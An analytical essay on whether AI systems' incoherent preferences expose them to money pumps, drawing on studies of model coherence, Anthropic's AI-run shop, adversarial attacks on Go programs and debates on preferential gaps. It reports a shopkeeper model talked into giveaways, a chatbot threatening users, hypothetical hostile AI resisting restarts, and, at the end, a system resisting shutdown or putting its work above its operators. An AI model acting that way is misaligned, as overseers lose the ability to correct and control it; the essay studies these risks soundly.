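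A model with thousands of options may well have a circle in its preferences among some of them. Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest that such circles become rare as models grow. Their formula makes x the likelier choice whenever x has the higher average value, so it can't reproduce Goldstein's circle, in which A ranks above B, B above C and C above A. If circles were common, the formula would not fit the models' choices so well. They also found that larger models choose more decisively, which makes the uncertainty that Goldstein's argument depends on less likely. Developers can make a model more decisive by rewarding it for giving the same answer every time.

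In practice, chatbots often pick an answer at random according to the probabilities. Goldstein says this makes matters worse, because a circle of swaps becomes possible as soon as two rankings have some probability. The loss may still be very small. In his example, a trader would need about five offers on average to take the model once around the circle. If A > B > C had a probability of 0.99 and C > B > A had 0.01, the model would refuse to swap A for C 99 times out of 100. A full circle would then take about 102 offers and earn the trader three cents, at a cent per swap.

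Goldstein's largest concession is that his argument applies only when the model answers each question in a separate conversation. If it can see its earlier answers, it could in principle choose A over B, then B over C, and then refuse to give up A for C. He compares this to a person who sticks with an earlier choice even when they now prefer something else. The fruit agent could have escaped Rabinowicz's persistent trader in the same way.

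A model has this protection only while it can see the earlier trades. A trader could get around it by opening a new conversation for each swap, and an AI system that serves thousands of customers in separate conversations would give traders many chances to do this. The operator could prevent this fairly easily by keeping a record of past trades and showing it to the model. However, Goldstein, who hopes people could use money pumps to drain hostile AI systems of resources, sees some advantage in short memories.

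### A different meaning of incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, report that larger models are sometimes more incoherent, which seems to contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But they use the word in another sense, for how erratic a model's mistakes are. They ask a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

**error = bias² + variance**

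Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of the total error. The table gives simple cases in which the right answer is 10.

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 and 15 equally often | 9 | 4 | 31% |
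| 7 and 13 equally often | 0 | 9 | 100% |

This score is a poor measure of vulnerability to money pumps. A model that made the same three circular choices every time could be exploited despite having no variance, while one that wavered between two good options could have a lot of variance without losing much. Erratic behaviour is more closely related to self-cancelling effort, since a system that changes its approach between attempts may undo its own work.

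Hägele and colleagues tested several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence was higher on the questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, the team also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much more erratic.

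The effect of model size depended on the task. As Qwen3 models got larger, their mistakes became less erratic on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Another test used small models trained to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger of these models had much less bias but only somewhat less variance, so a larger share of their error was erratic.

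Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even when a larger model behaves less erratically overall. If bias² falls from 70 to 10 and variance falls from 30 to 10, error-incoherence rises from 30 to 50 percent, although total error falls from 100 to 20. Total error matters more than the share to an owner worried about losses, but the share is more useful for deciding how to reduce that error.

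When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. If a model has a bias² of 4 and a variance of 12, averaging 12 attempts cuts its total error from 16 to 5. An agent with more computing power can average more attempts, but it can't average actions such as signing a contract, and averaging doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Allowing models to reason for longer reduced error-incoherence slightly in every model except Anthropic's Sonnet 4.

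The two studies are compatible because a large model can rank short descriptions consistently and still behave erratically on tasks that take many steps. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, so newer models may not follow the same trends.

### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put a version of its Claude model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a payment tablet, and staff could message the model to ask for products. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the model had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

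The AI system lost money running the shop. Staff persuaded it to issue discount codes and then to lower other prices because of those codes. It gave some items away, including a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal that had become a craze among the staff. The shop's value fell most steeply when the system bought many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it passed up the easy profit, replying only that it would keep the request in mind.

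Most of these losses don't require incoherent preferences. The shopkeeper carelessly priced the cubes without looking up what they cost, and it was too easily persuaded. Its discounts come closer to incoherence. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25 percent off when 99 percent of its customers worked at Anthropic. At that discount, an item that cost the shop $3 and was priced at $4 would earn nothing. The shopkeeper announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

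Anthropic suspects that training made the model too eager to help. If so, the model had two aims, pleasing customers and making a profit, and it pursued whichever one the latest message prompted. Cyert and March's firms also attend to their goals one at a time, but they usually have spare resources to cover the cost.

### What reduced the shop's losses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models and expanded the shop to New York and London. Weeks with losses became rare, and Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures. The shopkeeper now had to research a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. It could also see what it had paid for its stock and collect payment before placing an order. Customers paid more and waited longer as a result.

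A second AI system, which Anthropic installed as the shopkeeper's manager, helped less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, and these give up all the revenue from a sale instead of part of it. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. Hägele and colleagues' averaging experiment suggests that a second copy of a model is a poor safeguard because it can catch an occasional slip but will tend to approve a mistake that both copies make.

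The shop's losses shrank as its reach grew. Under the argument from exposure, they should have grown if nothing else had changed. But Anthropic introduced new models, tools and instructions during the same months, and its staff were getting tired of haggling, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

Customers could still fool the improved shopkeeper. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager. The shopkeeper believed this and announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. Both AI systems were also ready to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Neither mistake depends on circular preferences, so a perfectly consistent shopkeeper could have made both if it were equally trusting and ignorant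 of the law.

Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom, and they too found ways to get free goods. A summary in the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts losses in the office and newsroom trials at over $1,000, but the site labels the summary as AI-generated, so the figure is only a rough guide. A loss of that size is trivial for Anthropic but large for a business that sells snacks from a fridge.

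### Go programs that lose to weak players

The best programs for the board game Go are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat one of them, KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength, although it was trained with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

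The opponent is not good at Go, and even amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by steering the game toward positions with a large ring of KataGo's stones, which KataGo fails to recognize are in danger. Since KataGo beats professionals, the results form a circle. KataGo's preferences are not circular, though, because it consistently aims to win. It loses these games because it misjudges the rings, much as the misguided bettor was wrong about the coin.

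If KataGo's owner bet on it at even odds, the win rates would give the loss per dollar staked, which is e in the growth formula. When KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, the opponent won 97 percent of games, so the owner would lose 94 cents per dollar on average. When it examined 10 million, the opponent won 72 percent, and the loss would be 44 cents. Roughly 2,400 times as much search would therefore cut the loss by a little over half. If search is the resource, the exponent c is only about 0.1.

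Finding the weakness took a lot of computing, but Wang and colleagues report that human experts can learn the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The strategy also works against other leading Go programs, so an exploiter could search once and profit from many similar agents. While training a program to beat KataGo, however, the researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position they liked, and a real exploiter might not have that access.

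### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences and trained new opponents against each. In all the results below, the defended program examined about 65,000 positions per move. The last column shows what its owner would gain or lose by betting on it at even odds.

| Defence | New opponent's win rate | Result per dollar staked |
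|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 56% | 12-cent loss |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 16-cent gain |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% | 56-cent loss |

KataGo's developer made the first defence by adding positions from known attacks to the program's training. The updated program defended well against the original opponent but lost to new ones that used variations on the same strategy. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones. An opponent that exploited it won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched about 500 positions per move, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

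For the second defence, the team alternated between training an opponent to beat the program and training the program to beat that opponent. After nine rounds, the program could beat all the earlier opponents and won more often than it lost against the final one, which is still a poor record for such a strong program. A separately trained opponent that had used less than 5 percent of the program's computing power won 81 percent of games when the program examined about 500 positions per move. When the program examined about 4,000, the opponent's win rate dropped to 4 percent. Extra search therefore protected this program far better than it had protected the original KataGo.

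For the third defence, the team built a strong Go program with a different type of neural network, to test whether the usual type caused the blind spot. The new program had the same weakness. The team suspects that the cause may instead be that the programs learn by playing against themselves. A program that never plays an opponent with a different style is unlikely to discover what it misjudges.

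These defences fit the repair calculation, but most of the computing went into finding faults. Tseng and colleagues found that training a program against any one known attack took much less computing than finding the attack. In the nine-round defence, the search for attacks took 18 times as much computing as the training. An owner who stopped searching could still lose to an exploiter who carried on.

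## What follows for AI systems with far greater resources

KataGo plays Go far better than the people who learned to beat it, so a highly capable system can still have flaws that a weaker party can exploit. Even so, some writers on AI expect a powerful enough system to have removed any inconsistency that people could find.

### Whether people could spot an inconsistency

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (2015). The traveller in Yudkowsky's first example, like Omohundro's driver, has circular preferences among three cities. The traveller pays $50 for each taxi ride, and after three rides is back in Berkeley and $150 poorer.

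He also shows how the Allais paradox can cost someone money. The table gives his version of the two choices.

| Choice | Option A | Option B | What most people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million | A |
| 2 | 10% chance of $1 million | 9% chance of $5 million | B |

The second choice is the same as a 10 percent chance of facing the first. Suppose a switch, currently set to A, determines which option of the second choice a person gets. The person pays a cent to move it to B. The roll of a ten-sided die then determines whether they stay in the game. If they do, they face the first choice and pay another cent to move the switch back to A, so they have spent two cents to end up where they started. If they don't, they get nothing wherever the switch is, and have wasted one cent.

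Yudkowsky expects the agent, its programmers or its training process to remove such waste, even if nobody involved knows any decision theory.

Arbital doesn't predict perfect consistency, because it would take too much computing. A system might give a mathematical claim a 40 percent chance of being true, then think of a smaller result that would help prove it and give the two together a 50 percent chance. Two statements can't be more probable together than either is alone, so an observer who saw both figures could point out the mismatch. Arbital concludes only that people won't be able to say in advance where a highly optimized system will be seriously inconsistent. Any flaw simple enough for people to predict would be easy for the system to find, and any flaw large enough to matter would be worth fixing.

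Yudkowsky lists several ways a powerful system could remain incoherent. A flaw might do the system no harm, so even an easy repair would be pointless. Developers might get a powerful system by running a fixed program with enormous computing power, and then prevent it from changing itself. The process that produced the system might also overlook a particular kind of inconsistency. Training language models to predict text could be such a process, if Goldstein is right that predicting text leads to circular choices. Yudkowsky warns developers not to rely on coherence as a safety measure.

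The Go programs are an imperfect test of Yudkowsky's claim, because their weakness is a misjudgment rather than an inconsistency. Still, variations on the known attacks kept working after KataGo's developer trained it against them, so people could predict roughly where a much stronger player was weak. But KataGo can't redesign itself, so it falls under one of Yudkowsky's exceptions.

Even if he is right, a system that looks coherent to people may still be losing resources. Observers would see the flaws they understand disappear as the system grew and might conclude that the exponent c in the growth formula was large, but they couldn't measure the losses from flaws they didn't understand.

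### Pressure that depends on the situation

Bales defends the weaker conclusion that pressure will move advanced AI systems toward consistency, though not necessarily in every situation. He thinks this is especially true of situations they often encounter, and even more so where exploitation is a serious risk.

Suppose one fault costs an AI system a cent in each of 1,000 decisions a day, and another costs it $100 once a year. The first costs $3,650 a year, so a $2,000 repair would pay for itself in under seven months. Repairing the second for the same price would take twenty years to pay for itself. But if exploiters discovered the second fault and used it every day, it would cost $36,500 a year and become more urgent to fix than the first.

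Growth can weaken this protection. Developers mostly correct an AI system in the situations they train and test it in. A system that acquires a thousand times as many resources may start making decisions unlike any it made before, such as buying whole companies. Its highest-stakes decisions would then be the ones its developers had done the least to make consistent.

Bales also points out that money pumps don't support all four axioms, since nobody has found one for continuity. A system violates continuity if it will always pay a cent to remove any risk of some catastrophe, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion. But it gets something for its money each time, so it suffers no guaranteed loss. Greater reach could still make the habit expensive. If the system noticed a billion such risks a year, it would spend $10 million removing them.

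### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley says no theorem proves that an agent must be an expected utility maximizer or else risk choosing a dominated strategy, as writers on AI safety often claim. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses, and Dutch book theorems restrict beliefs but not preferences.

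Thornley's main counterexample is an agent that violates completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. But they may find the two so hard to compare that they still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

A gap in preferences can lead to a loss. Someone who has the egg and a dollar might swap both for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone. They had no preference against either trade, but they are now a dollar poorer. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. An agent that had given up the egg and the dollar would therefore keep the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the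 album.

The fruit agent can't use this solution because Thornley's proof that the policy never conflicts with an agent's preferences assumes that those preferences don't go in a circle. He shows that an agent can avoid sure losses without being an expected utility maximizer, but he doesn't show that every kind of incoherence is harmless.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book defending money-pump arguments, rejects policies of this kind. Once the agent has the album, it can no longer get the egg and the dollar. Gustafsson argues that losing that option gives the agent no reason to refuse the egg alone. Thornley replies that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while the argument about AI concerns what systems will actually do. Gustafsson doesn't see why his principle should be less plausible for artificial agents. Thornley seems to have the better case when it comes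 to predicting behaviour, because a developer could program a system to check its past choices whether or not philosophers consider that rational.

### Whether an agent would fill the gaps

*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, objects on more practical grounds that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often do better by its own standards if it commits to filling them.

In one example, two friends share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

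Suppose they get one offer an evening for 300 evenings. On 100 evenings they have a mushroom pizza and could swap it for anchovy, but John refuses. On the other 200 they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni, but David refuses. They could agree that John will accept all his swaps and David will accept half of his, chosen at random. The table shows what they would eat on average.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
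|---|---|---|---|
| Without the agreement | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| With the agreement | 0 | 200 | 100 |

The friends eat as much anchovy as before, and they get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps like this one have an incentive to complete their preferences. They acknowledge that the friends might not reach an agreement if the friends expected different offers. They also challenge economists who think no single scale of value describes a real market. If those economists are right, someone should be able to make money by arranging such agreements.

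In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley answers that the friends do badly because they judge each swap on its own. An agent that knew it could later exchange anchovy for pepperoni would accept the anchovy without filling any gap. Wentworth objects that real agents usually don't know which offers will come. Thornley replies that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a pepperoni offer, it can compare the mushroom pizza with an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni.

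Thornley admits, however, that an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no reason to keep them. If it comes to prefer the egg to the album, it will choose the egg, which it never considered worse. So if developers benefit from filling the gaps, or training rewards filling them, the agent may not resist.

Greater reach creates another difficulty for Thornley's policy, which requires an agent to know what it has turned down. Suppose one copy of an AI system swaps the egg and a dollar for the album, and another copy, with no record of that trade, swaps the album for the egg alone. Each copy follows the policy, but together they lose a dollar. To prevent this, the copies would have to share their records, which takes more work as their number grows.

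### Taking resources from a hostile system

Goldstein proposes that people could use AI systems' incoherence as a defence against them. He imagines that by 2040 language models outperform people at every task and control large resources throughout the economy, and that their goals then begin to conflict with ours. If the models' choices are circular, people could repeatedly offer them the same trades until they had far fewer resources. The models might keep accepting even if they knew what was happening.

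How well this works depends on how quickly people can run the pump. Suppose a system has $1 billion and loses three cents each time it goes round the circle, which takes five offers, as in one of Goldstein's examples. At a thousand offers a second, it would lose about $190 million a year and, without any income, last a little over five years. But if it were 99 percent certain of one ranking, a circle would take about 102 offers. It would then lose only about $9 million a year, which a 1 percent return on its money would more than cover. Higher fees would drain the system faster if it agreed to pay them.

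The plan has a serious problem because, as Goldstein himself points out, a model can choose consistently while it can see its earlier answers. He therefore suggests that short conversations may be safer. In 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, after longer ones led it to threaten users. But Goldstein also thinks a system that develops goals during a long conversation might resist being restarted, because a fresh conversation could lead to different goals.

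A money pump, which exploits an agent's incoherent preferences through a series of losing trades, might slow a careless hostile system for a while, but it would be unwise to depend on one against a capable system. A hostile system would have every reason to keep its own record of past trades, and it could do this outside the conversation. It could also refuse to trade with people and take what it wanted. People couldn't rehearse the plan against the system without risking that it would notice the flaw in its preferences and repair it. If they deliberately left the flaw in place, thieves could exploit it too, long before the system became hostile.

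### Many copies with one flaw

A company can expand an AI system by running more copies of it. Suppose it runs 30,000 copies, each controlling $1,000, and they share a flaw that lets a trader take 0.1 percent of the money each copy controls. As with the thousand shoppers, a trader who would never search for the flaw to get $1 from one copy might well search for it to get $30,000 from all of them.

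Once a trader knows the flaw, the number of exposed decisions grows in proportion to the number of copies, and so do the system's resources. In the growth formula, a is 1 and b is 0, so the share of resources lost stays constant unless the flaw is repaired. But the amount lost per day grows with the number of copies. If a single copy lost $1 a day, it would take 82 years to lose $30,000, while 30,000 copies would lose that much in a day.

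Copying also makes repair cheaper per copy. If one correction costs $50,000 and works for every copy, it pays for itself in less than two days. Correcting a million copies would cost the same, so c could be close to 1 for a flaw that all of them share. The main uncertainty is how long the company would take to notice the flaw. A loss of $1 looks trivial in any one copy's accounts, but ten days of such losses would cost the company 1 percent of its resources. A second copy assigned to check the first might not notice either, as Anthropic found when its AI shopkeeper's manager ran on the same model.

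Copies of an AI system can undo one another's work. If any two of them might conflict, the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of copies: 100 copies form 4,950 pairs, and 30,000 form about 450 million. If one pair in a million conflicts each day and each conflict wastes $10, 100 copies waste an average of about 5 cents a day, and 30,000 waste about $4,500.

| Copies | Total resources | Daily waste | Share of resources |
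|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $0.05 | 0.00005% |
| 30,000 | $30 million | $4,500 | 0.015% |

Here a is about 2, so the share lost grows in proportion to resources. If each copy worked with the same few others no matter how many copies there were, a would be 1 and the share would stay constant. Nobody seems to know which case better describes large groups of AI agents, and it probably depends on how their owners divide the work.

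### Rivals of equal ability

Yudkowsky's argument gives little reason to think a system is safe from rivals as capable as it is. Such rivals may be able to predict flaws that people can't. A rival that obtained a copy of the system's program could also privately test millions of offers on the copy, then present only the ones that worked to the original. This would make it easier to find offers that work, so the system would become worth exploiting at a smaller size.

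If the system has several rivals, competition among them might protect it from some losses. In Laibson and Yariv's model of markets, traders bid against one another until none can profit from a consumer's changing preferences. That protection fails if only one rival has the goods the system needs, or if the rivals care more about weakening the system than about making a profit.

Rivalry also affects when a repair is worthwhile. Suppose a flaw wastes 0.5 percent of a system's resources a year, and a one-time repair uses 2 percent. The repair would take about four years to save as much as it used. If the system expects a decisive contest within two years, it will do better to leave the flaw alone, unless a rival is likely to find the flaw and increase the losses from it.

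The exponents a and c matter most here, and c depends on whether equal ability favours the attacker or the defender. The Go experiments give mixed evidence, since attackers needed much less computing power than the programs they beat, but extra search protected one of the defended programs well. Go also has fixed rules, and a player can't refuse the next move the way a trader can refuse an offer. So it is hard to say whether two powerful AI systems would find each other's inconsistencies faster than they could repair their own.

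### A system with no capable rival

If no other party can find or use a system's flaws, the system loses nothing to exploitation, but it can still waste resources by working against itself. Suppose it keeps moving its main research centre between three sites, like the traveller in the taxi, and each move uses up 0.1 percent of its resources. If it moves once a month, it loses about 1.2 percent a year.

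This wouldn't threaten its survival. If its resources would otherwise grow by 5 percent a year, they would still grow by about 3.7 percent. After a century, it would have about 40 times its original resources instead of about 132 times. If it wanted to build as many telescopes as possible, it would build less than a third of the number it could have.

The exponent b is close to 1 in this example because the cost of moving grows with the system. If the research centre always cost the same to move, b would be 0 and the loss would soon be trivial. The number of departments, copies or projects that can interfere with one another determines a.

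The exponent c is the hardest to estimate. Of the three routes to consistency that Grace describes, competition would no longer apply, and the system's makers might no longer be able to change it, in which case it would have to reform itself. It would have ample resources for the work, but it would also have to notice the waste and regard it as a problem. Without a similar, more consistent system for comparison, it might never discover that it could have grown faster. Omohundro's reasoning implies that it would look for such waste anyway, but no one has observed a system in this position.

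### Costs that fall on other people

The growth formula includes only the system's own losses. Suppose an AI system schedules operations for hospitals and tries to keep both waiting lists and overtime low. On Monday it books extra operations to shorten the list, and on Wednesday it cancels them to reduce overtime. Each cancellation costs the system $10 in administration and costs the patient the equivalent of $1,000 in lost pay and a longer illness. The table compares a small system with a large one that has the same fault.

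| | Small system | Large system |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Cancellations a year | 100 | 10,000 |
| System's loss | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Share of its resources | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Harm to patients | $100,000 | $10 million |

The system's loss falls to a tenth of its former share, while the harm to patients becomes a hundred times larger. Similarly, the customers of Akerlof and Yellen's firms bore the full loss from errors that cost the firms almost nothing.

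The system may also have too little reason to fix the fault. A $2 million repair would take twenty years to pay for itself through lower administrative costs, but only about ten weeks if the law made the owner compensate the patients. A rich system's ability to absorb its own losses therefore doesn't make other people safe, and may be one reason the harm to them continues.

Repairing incoherence can also make things worse for other people. Thornley hopes that developers can use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. If a system filled those gaps to get better results from its trades, it might also acquire a reason to keep running. A system might also resolve a conflict between finishing its work and obeying its operators by deciding that the work always comes first. It would then waste less effort, but its operators would have lost control of it.
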